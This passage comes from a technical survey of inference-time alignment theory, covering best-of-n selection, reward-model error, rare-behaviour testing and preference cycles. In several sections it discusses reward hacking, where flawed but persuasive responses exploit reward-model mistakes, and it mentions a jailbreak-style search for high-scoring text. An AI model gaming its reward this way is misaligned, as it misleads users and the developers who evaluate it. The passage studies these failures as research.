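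This is consistent with the theorems, which take the base model's distribution as given. A model that reasons at length has a different distribution from one that answers immediately, and best-of-n can improve either. Written reasoning has less of an advantage when a task doesn't break down into steps, or when the model errs so often at each step that long solutions usually fail. At 80 percent accuracy per choice, the written solution would succeed only about 1 percent of the time.

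Long reasoning also takes more time than repeated sampling if a developer has enough hardware to generate, for example, 25 short answers at once, because the tokens of a long solution must be generated one after another. Backtracking has the same disadvantage. In practice, developers combine long reasoning with repeated sampling. Sriraman and Block note that the reinforcement learning used to train models for long reasoning relies on many parallel samples to estimate the rewards.

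### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt to x′ changes the base model's distribution over responses, and the limits on selection do not restrict how large this change can be. In the extreme case, the prompt contains the answer and asks the model to repeat it.

Suppose an added instruction in the running example raises the probability of the good answer from 0.10 to 0.40 and leaves the flawed answer at 0.01. The number of draws needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one good answer falls from 29 to 6. The highest mean true reward that best-of-n can achieve rises from 0.678, reached with 19 draws, to 0.824, reached with 7.

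But a new prompt can also change how often the reward model makes mistakes. If the same instruction makes the base model more persuasive in general and raises the probability of the flawed answer to 0.10, the squared reward error also rises, from 0.01 to 0.10, even though the reward model gives every response the same score as before. Best-of-n then does best with only 3 draws, and its mean true reward is 0.581, lower than with the original prompt.

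| Prompt | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Best n | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 19 | 0.678 |
| New, flawed answer still rare | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.824 |
| New, flawed answer more common | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.581 |

Coverage, reward error and the best n depend on the prompt as well as the model, so an estimate made under one prompt may be wrong under another, even if both ask the same question.

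Prompt changes also make queries harder to count. A developer who tries 50 instructions and keeps the best one has used draws to evaluate all 50. If the program shows the model its previous draft and asks for a revision, the draws are not independent, because a mistake in the draft can carry over into every revision. The 0.9ⁿ calculation would then overestimate the chance of missing the good answer if the drafts help, and underestimate it if they mislead. The true reward still has to measure how well the response answers the original prompt, so a program should normally score it as r(x, y), not r(x′, y).

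### Internal representations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, that summarise what it has read. Huang and colleagues suggest using these representations to design better selection algorithms, but leave the idea to future work. Rohatgi and colleagues already use them as input to their value functions for tasks with a large vocabulary. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, mention an existing method that alters a model's representations during generation to increase the predicted reward.

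Representations alone don't remove the lower bound on regret of ¼ · √(C · ε²) because, like likelihoods, they aren't guaranteed to contain any information about the true reward. The same is true of token-by-token access. A better guarantee requires assuming some connection between the representations and the true reward.

Foster and colleagues make such an assumption in a different setting, where the algorithm can request the true reward, possibly with noise, of responses it has drawn. It also receives d numerical features that describe each response. The difference in true reward between two responses to the same prompt is a weighted sum of the differences in their features, with unknown weights. This corresponds to a language model in which a developer trains only the last layer.

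The features let the algorithm learn about responses it has not evaluated. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features and the feedback has no noise, then ten suitably different evaluations determine all the weights. The algorithm can then compute the reward of any other response from its features.

SpannerSampling, the algorithm of Foster and colleagues, draws many responses but evaluates only some of them. In its first phase, it draws responses in pairs and requests rewards for a pair only if the difference between their features is poorly represented among the pairs already evaluated. In its second phase, it repeatedly fits the weights to the rewards collected so far, uses them to select a promising response from many draws, and requests rewards for that response and for one random draw. The total number of evaluations depends on the number of features and the desired accuracy, but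 not on the base model's coverage.

The number of draws still depends on coverage. Foster and colleagues prove that, when d is large enough, any algorithm in their framework needs a number of draws at least proportional to the smaller of C∞ and e^(1/(2β)), unless it evaluates at least an eighth of all possible responses. C∞ is the uniform coverage of the best distribution under a KL penalty of strength β. The bound holds even if the algorithm can also sample from reweighted versions of the model. In the proof, one hidden response has a high reward, and the algorithm learns its features only by drawing it. SpannerSampling needs roughly C∞ draws for each response even after it has finished learning.

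Combining features with token-by-token access can remove this dependence. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose number of queries depends on the largest density ratio of a single token instead of a complete response. However, it requires the best distribution to have a particular form at every token, which a reward that is a weighted sum of features doesn't guarantee. They describe the result as a proof of concept, since the number of queries grows much faster with the problem's other quantities than it does for SpannerSampling.

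### Rare outputs

Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare behaviour. Suppose a developer draws n responses and none of them shows some harmful behaviour. If the behaviour has probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −log 0.05 is about 3. After 3,000 clean draws, the developer can only conclude that the behaviour occurs less than about once in 1,000 responses. A million users could still encounter it up to 1,000 times. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean draws.

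Selection can make a rare behaviour more common, because best-of-n can multiply the probability of any set of responses by up to n. If the developer tests single draws and then deploys best-of-64, the upper bound on the behaviour's probability after 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1 percent to 6.4 percent. The true figure would be much lower if the reward model gives the behaviour low scores, but the tests can't show whether it does, since they contain no examples of the behaviour to score.

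Access to token probabilities can make rare events much easier to measure. If the behaviour consists of one particular next token, the model computes its probability directly, and no sampling is necessary. For longer behaviours, a developer can use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a harmful response requires three unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 percent, so that the response occurs once in a million draws. The developer can modify the sampler to make each of these choices half the time. The harmful response then appears in one draw out of eight, and each appearance counts as

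(0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008

of a response. The average is 0.000008/8, or one in a million, which is the correct probability. With 100 draws, the standard error is about 26 percent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 14 million draws to be this precise.

Importance sampling requires the developer to know which choices lead to the behaviour. If the model can reach the same harmful result by another route that the modified sampler rarely takes, the estimate will probably be too low, and the developer will not be able to detect the error from the sample. The 3/n bound is much less precise but requires no knowledge of how the behaviour arises.

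A developer who can read the model's internals can also extrapolate from how close the model comes to the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour occurs when an internal score exceeds zero, and that over 1,000 random prompts the score has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the behaviour occurs on about three prompts in ten million, which is far too rare to measure directly with 1,000 samples. But suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a phrase that triggers the behaviour by a separate mechanism. The sample has a 90 percent chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the extrapolated rate would be too low by a factor of more than 300. Extrapolation therefore needs far fewer samples than direct measurement, but it relies on an assumption about the model that is hardest to check for the rarest behaviours.

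### When a draw is an action

Best-of-n assumes that a rejected response has no effect. This is true of text that a program deletes before anyone reads it, but not if the model can send emails, buy things or edit files while it produces a response, because rejecting the response afterward doesn't undo these actions.

Suppose the flawed answer in the running example deletes an important file. There is a 17 percent chance that at least one of 19 draws deletes the file. A perfect reward model would give this response the lowest score and almost never select it, but the file would already be deleted.

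This reverses the advice to draw as many responses as possible when using rules that limit reward hacking. Choosing at random from the top tenth of responses keeps the average harm of the returned response to at most ten times that of a single draw, however large n is. But if every draw takes effect, the expected harm adds up over all n draws. In the running example, the model would try to delete the file ten times on average in 1,000 draws.

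The draws may also stop being independent. If one attempt deletes a file, later attempts start without it and may fail for that reason. If several attempts buy tickets for the same train, the train may be full before the last attempt, and a response that would have been good on its own becomes useless.

A developer can restore the original assumptions by running each attempt in a copy of the environment and carrying out only the selected one. This works as long as the copy behaves like the real environment and the attempts have no effects outside it. The developer can also have the model write several plans, score them with the reward model, and execute only one, but the reward model then has to judge each plan without seeing its results.

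Backtracking depends on the ability to undo a step. A program generating text can always delete the last token and try another. Foster and colleagues' second algorithm also works for other sequences of decisions, but only where the program can return to a situation it has already visited. This is usually possible in a simulator but not in an email account, where a sent message can't be taken back.

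## What the abstraction leaves out about the reward model

The theorems describe a reward model by its average error on the base model's responses. That average doesn't show which responses the reward model gets wrong, and the same average error can cause no loss or a total loss after selection, depending on which responses those are. Most of the theory also doesn't consider how a developer could learn the reward model, and it assumes that people's preferences follow from a single true score.

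### Two reward models with the same error

The reward model in the running example errs only on the flawed answer, whereas a second one could differ from the true reward by 0.1 on every answer.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Original score | Score from second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Good | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Flawed but persuasive | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

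Both reward models have a squared error of 0.01, but the second model's errors are too small to change the ranking, so its best-of-n answers only get better as n grows.

| n | Mean true reward, original model | Mean true reward, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.678 | 0.819 |
| 100 | 0.329 | 0.900 |
| 1000 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

A bound that depends on squared error has to cover the worse of these two models, so it is very loose for the other.

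Pairwise error distinguishes the two reward models, at 0.0198 for the original and zero for the second. But it can also be similar for models that give different best-of-n results. A third reward model might rank the flawed answer above the ordinary one but below the good one. It gets a comparison wrong when one draw is flawed and the other is ordinary, which has a probability of 2 × 0.89 × 0.01 = 0.0178. This is close to the original model's pairwise error, but only errors at the very top of the ranking matter for large n, so best-of-n with the third model also approaches 0.9. A large batch almost always contains a good answer, and the third model ranks good answers highest.

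### Heavy-tailed errors

A real reward model probably makes small errors on most responses and large errors on a few. The effect of strong selection then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this by writing the score as

r = r⋆ + X

where X is the reward model's error, which varies from response to response. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

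e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

In other words, the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution has light tails, while a power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x² has heavy ones. (Best-of-Tails uses "heavy tail" differently, for prompts where many responses score close to the maximum.)

Suppose half of a base model's responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model's errors don't depend on whether a response is good or bad. A program returns a random response from those that score at least t. The table gives the probability that this response is good under three error distributions: a standard normal, an exponential with P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, and the power law above, for x of at least 1.

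| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.731 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.692 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.731 | 0.610 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.552 |

To reach a given threshold, a bad response needs an error one point larger than a good response does. With normal errors, that extra point becomes less and less likely as the threshold rises. With power-law errors, an error of 10 is almost as common as an error of 9, so the good response's advantage disappears as the threshold rises, and selection ends up no better than a random draw.

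Kwa and colleagues prove both outcomes in general for errors independent of the true reward. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the true reward a lighter one, the mean true reward above the threshold returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, that mean grows without limit. An error whose tail is not heavy may still not be light enough, as the exponential case in the table shows.

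The theorems concern thresholds, but the result for heavy tails also applies to best-of-n when scores don't tie. Given the second-highest score in a batch, the winner is distributed like a single draw from the base model, conditioned on scoring higher. Best-of-n is therefore a threshold rule with a random threshold that rises as n grows.

Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty used in RLHF. Suppose the probability of a score above x under the base model is 1/x². A new distribution raises the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000, but keeps the base model's relative probabilities within the groups above and below that threshold. The mean score rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. If error causes the extreme scores, users gain almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues show that whenever scores are heavy-tailed, some distribution has an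 arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small divergence. They call a very high score with no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". Average coverage does reflect the shift, and is about 100 in this example.

In training with a KL penalty, a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this problem, and a developer can sometimes get one by transforming the scores. A transformation that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't help best-of-n, because the same response still has the highest score. Clipping the scores at a maximum does help, because responses at the maximum tie, and breaking ties at random stops selection from getting any stronger. But clipping can introduce its own errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for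 very large gains and losses.

### When errors depend on quality

The positive result for light-tailed errors requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. They show that it isn't enough for errors to be light-tailed and zero on average. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model errs only on responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Almost all responses with a score of 10 then come from this middle range, because an error of 9 is far more likely than a true reward of 10. Raising the threshold further can't bring the mean true reward above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but very high scores favour the upper end of the range, so it should be 1. With independent errors there would be no limit.)

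Dependent errors can also do more damage than heavy-tailed ones. An independent error can at worst reduce selection to the base model's average, which is 0.357 in the running example. Best-of-n falls to zero in that example because the error is on the worst response, even though the scores never exceed 1.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, which suggests light tails, but its scores on random token sequences were harder to interpret. They also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed to find jailbreaks. The sequences they found were so improbable that a model returning the best one 1 percent of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats, but its mean score would rise by only about 0.02.

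These measurements are of scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely, but they don't show whether the highest-scoring responses are good. A sample of 16,000 responses also has an 85 percent chance of missing a flaw that appears once in 100,000. Earlier experiments had found reward hacking, which light-tailed, independent errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike, though they acknowledge that a better search might find heavy tails.

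### Errors on a single prompt

The theorems use the reward model's squared error on one prompt and on the base model's own responses. Developers more often know a reward model's average accuracy on a test set of many prompts, with responses from several models.

Averaging the reward model's squared error over prompts is enough to bound average regret, but regret on a particular prompt can still be high. A mean squared error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.01 on every prompt, or an error of 1 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a coverage of 10, the term √(C · ε²) is about 0.32 on every prompt in the first case. In the second case, the average regret due to reward error is at most 0.01, but the reward model may be useless on the affected prompts.

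Measuring the error on one prompt requires true rewards for many responses to it. In the running example, 30 random draws have a 74 percent chance of containing no flawed answer, in which case the estimated error would be zero. A developer can learn more from 30 labels by running best-of-19 thirty times and labelling only the winners. About 17 percent of the winners are flawed, so the chance of missing the problem falls to 0.3 percent. This takes 570 draws instead of 30, which is worthwhile when labels cost more than draws. However, this method measures the error only at n = 19, and a larger n could reveal other errors.

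### Learning the reward from labelled responses

A bound that includes the reward model's error doesn't show how many labels a developer would need to make that error small. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study learning and selection together, without assuming a reward model. Their setting has four parts:

- The true reward is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for all others. The learner doesn't know this function, but knows a class of functions that includes it.
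- For almost every prompt, the base model gives an acceptable response with probability at least γ.
- The training data contain m random prompts, with n base-model responses to each and a correct label for every response.
- At test time, the learner receives a new prompt and n unlabelled responses, and must return an acceptable one.

A class is alignment learnable if finite values of n and m are enough to reach any permitted failure rate η with high probability. These values must work for every true reward in the class, every prompt distribution, and every base model that satisfies the condition on γ.

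Hanneke and colleagues' main theorem is that a class of functions is alignment learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. Given d pairs of responses, where the two responses in each pair answer the same prompt, there are 2ᵈ ways to choose one winner from each pair. The class shatters the pairs if, for every such choice, it contains a function that accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs.

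Learning can be impossible. Suppose there are infinitely many prompts, each a yes-or-no question, and the class allows every pattern of correct answers. The learner then can't use labels for some questions to infer the answers to others. The alignment dimension is infinite, and the learner can only guess on a new question, even though the base model may give the correct answer half the time.

At the other extreme, suppose each prompt comes from a user with a secret length limit, and a response is acceptable if it is within the limit. No function in this class accepts a longer response and rejects a shorter one, so the class can't shatter even one pair, and its alignment dimension is zero. The learner needs no labels because it can return the shortest of the responses it has drawn, which is acceptable if any of them is.

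This second case adapts an example that Hanneke and colleagues use to criticise the usual approach of learning a reward function first and then applying it to each new batch. A learned rule that only accepts or rejects would have to guess each new user's limit. If one draw is just within the limit and another is just beyond it, the rule will usually accept both or reject both. A numerical score, such as the negative of the length, would solve the problem here, but it remains open whether learning numerical scores would be enough in general.

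They also consider a pessimistic rule that accepts a response only if every function consistent with the training data accepts it. In another of their examples, the class is learnable, but this rule accepts neither of two responses to a new prompt because some consistent functions accept only the first and others accept only the second.

### A learned comparator and a tournament

Their own method learns to compare responses instead of scoring them:

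1. For each training prompt, pick two responses at random and keep the pair if exactly one is acceptable.
2. Use these pairs to train a comparator that predicts which of two responses is acceptable.
3. For a new prompt, compare every pair among the n responses and give the winner of each comparison a point.
4. Return the response with the most points.

Suppose b of the n responses are unacceptable, at least one is acceptable, and the comparator is right about every pair that contains one of each. Every acceptable response then beats all b unacceptable ones, so it has at least b points. An unacceptable response can beat only other unacceptable ones, so it has at most b − 1. The response with the most points is therefore acceptable, even if the comparator's decisions between two acceptable or two unacceptable responses contradict one another.

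The method succeeds with probability at least 1 − η on a new prompt if

n ≥ (1/γ) · log(2/η)

and m is proportional to (n²/η) · (d + log(1/δ)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the alignment dimension and δ is the permitted chance that the training data are misleading. With γ = 0.10, the probability of the good answer in the running example, and η = 0.05, the learner needs 37 draws. These form 666 pairs. The proof requires all the mixed pairs to come out right, so the comparator may be wrong on only about one random pair in 27,000.

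Doubling n roughly quadruples the number of training prompts the formula requires. Extra draws make an acceptable response more likely to appear, but they also give the comparator more chances to make a mistake, just as they expose more of a reward model's errors in best-of-n. Nobody has shown that the dependence on n² is necessary, and Hanneke and colleagues leave the best possible sample size as an open question.

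The result replaces an assumed reward error with a number of labels, which a developer can control. But it assumes that every label is correct and that the class contains the true reward. It does not yet cover graded rewards or preferences, and it gives no estimate of the alignment dimension of a neural reward model. Hanneke and colleagues connect their binary rewards to tasks with automatic checkers. The method would be most useful when a checker is available for the training problems but not for new ones, for example when the training problems come from a textbook with an answer key.

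### Preferences that no score can represent

A comparator can contradict itself, and so can the combined preferences of a group of people. Suppose users rank three responses, A, B and C, as follows:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 20% | B | C | A |
| 40% | C | A | B |

Each user's preferences are consistent, but 80 percent of users prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. No score r can match these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

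A reward model trained on the same number of comparisons for each pair would rank A first, because A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average. Best-of-n would then return A whenever A was among the samples, even though 60 percent of users prefer C to A. More data or a better reward model of the same kind wouldn't help.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, treat the problem as a game between two players. Each player chooses a distribution over responses, and a random user decides which player's response is better. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing distributions. In this example, the equilibrium returns A and B 20 percent of the time each and C 60 percent of the time. Against this mixture, A has a win rate of

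0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5

and so do B and C. No alternative is preferable to the mixture for more than half of the users.

### Nash alignment at inference time

The algorithms of Hosseini and colleagues draw n responses from the base model. For each pair of responses, they use a preference model to estimate the probability that a random user prefers one to the other, instead of scoring each response separately. This takes n(n − 1)/2 queries, so 64 draws require 2,016 queries, compared with 64 for best-of-n.

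The first algorithm, Best-of-Nash, arranges the estimates in a table, solves a linear program to find the equilibrium among the n responses, and returns a response drawn from that equilibrium. The second, Nash Mirror Descent, starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly gives more weight to responses that do well against the current mixture. Its output distribution is the average of the distributions from all rounds. Both algorithms make the same queries, but the remaining computation grows more slowly with n for Nash Mirror Descent.

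They measure success by the duality gap, which for any distribution q equals

2 × (highest win rate of any response against q) − 1

The gap is zero at equilibrium. In the example above, always returning A has a gap of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, because C beats A 60 percent of the time.

Let ε_P² be the mean squared error of the preference model's estimates on two independent draws from the base model. Let C_max be the highest average coverage that any distribution can have, which is 1 divided by the probability of the base model's rarest response. If n is at least 4 · C_max · log(2/ε_P), Best-of-Nash satisfies

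Duality gap ≤ 3 · C_max · ε_P

Nash Mirror Descent has the same guarantee with 5 in place of 3. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which every algorithm has a gap of at least C_max · ε_P / (2√2), so this guarantee is the best possible up to a constant factor.

However, this guarantee has little practical value for long responses. Since probabilities add up to 1, a base model can't have more than C_max possible responses, so the theorem requires more draws than there are responses. In the running example, the base model has three responses and a C_max of 100, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.3 would take about 3,040 draws even with an ε_P of 0.001. If even one response had a probability of 10⁻²³, the theorem would require more than 10²³ draws.

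Hosseini and colleagues conclude that alignment with general preferences is fundamentally harder than reward-based selection, where the optimal regret grows only with the square root of coverage. Part of the difference comes from how success is measured. In the reward-based theory, an analyst can choose a comparator that the base model covers well, while the opponent in the duality gap can use any response, including the rarest.

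In experiments, the algorithms worked with far fewer samples. Hosseini and colleagues used 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter model, on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A separate language model judged the chosen responses against reference answers. The table gives win rates in percent, with ties counting as half a win.

| Dataset | Single draw | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda rule |
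|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 |

The Borda rule uses the same pairwise estimates but returns the response with the highest average estimate against the other candidates. It did almost as well as the equilibrium methods. A win rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of up to five points, so these small differences are weak evidence that computing an equilibrium helps.

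The similarity arises because the Borda winner beat every other candidate in direct comparison in 73.8 percent of the batches that Hosseini and colleagues examined, and the equilibrium then consists of that response alone. The remaining batches don't all contain a cycle at the top, because a response other than the Borda winner may beat all the rest. The percentage is based on the preference model's estimates, which may contain more or fewer cycles than people's preferences.

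Another test compared a reward model and a preference model trained on the same HelpSteer2 data, starting from the same language model. With 128 draws, best-of-n with the reward model had a win rate of 64 percent, and Best-of-Nash with the preference model had a win rate of 68 percent. The difference may reflect an advantage of reading two responses side by side, even where preferences contain no cycles. None of these tests measures the duality gap, which is what the theory's guarantee covers.

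### Whether a true reward exists

Sriraman and Block doubt that comparisons alone determine a numerical true reward. They call the expected reward a somewhat artificial construct, which most empirical work justifies by assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the gap between two responses' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other, so data can contradict the model. If 73 percent of people prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C must be about 2 and about 88 percent must prefer A to C. If only 75 percent do, no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three comparisons.

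Win rate does not require the gaps between rewards to be meaningful, but Sriraman and Block still use r⋆ to decide which response wins, so their theory assumes that all responses have a consistent order. The cycle between A, B and C violates this weaker assumption too.

Even when preferences are cyclic, each response can still have a value, defined as the share of users who prefer it to a fresh draw from the base model. This value depends on the base model. If the base model gives A, B and C equally often, A has the highest value, 0.57, and C has 0.50. If it gives A and C 45 percent of the time each and B only 10 percent of the time, A's value falls to 0.485 and C's rises to 0.535. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, but the best response changes. A true reward defined this way therefore can't serve as a fixed standard for comparing base models.

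Some tasks avoid the problem because their answers can be checked. A proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, whatever people prefer. The mean true reward is then the proportion of correct responses, and the choice between mean reward and win rate hardly matters. If a method is correct with probability a and the base model with probability b, the method's win rate is

½ + (a − b)/2

Raising accuracy from 40 to 70 percent gives a win rate of 65 percent. Sriraman and Block accept that expected true reward is meaningful when rewards are binary.

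This reply covers only what the checker tests. A program can pass every test in a suite and still be wrong on other inputs, or be too confusing to maintain. And if the checker is available when the model is in use, the developer can use it to select responses directly, so reward error disappears and only coverage limits best-of-n. Reward error matters most for tasks such as conversation and creative writing, where it is also least clear that the reward model has a true reward to approximate.
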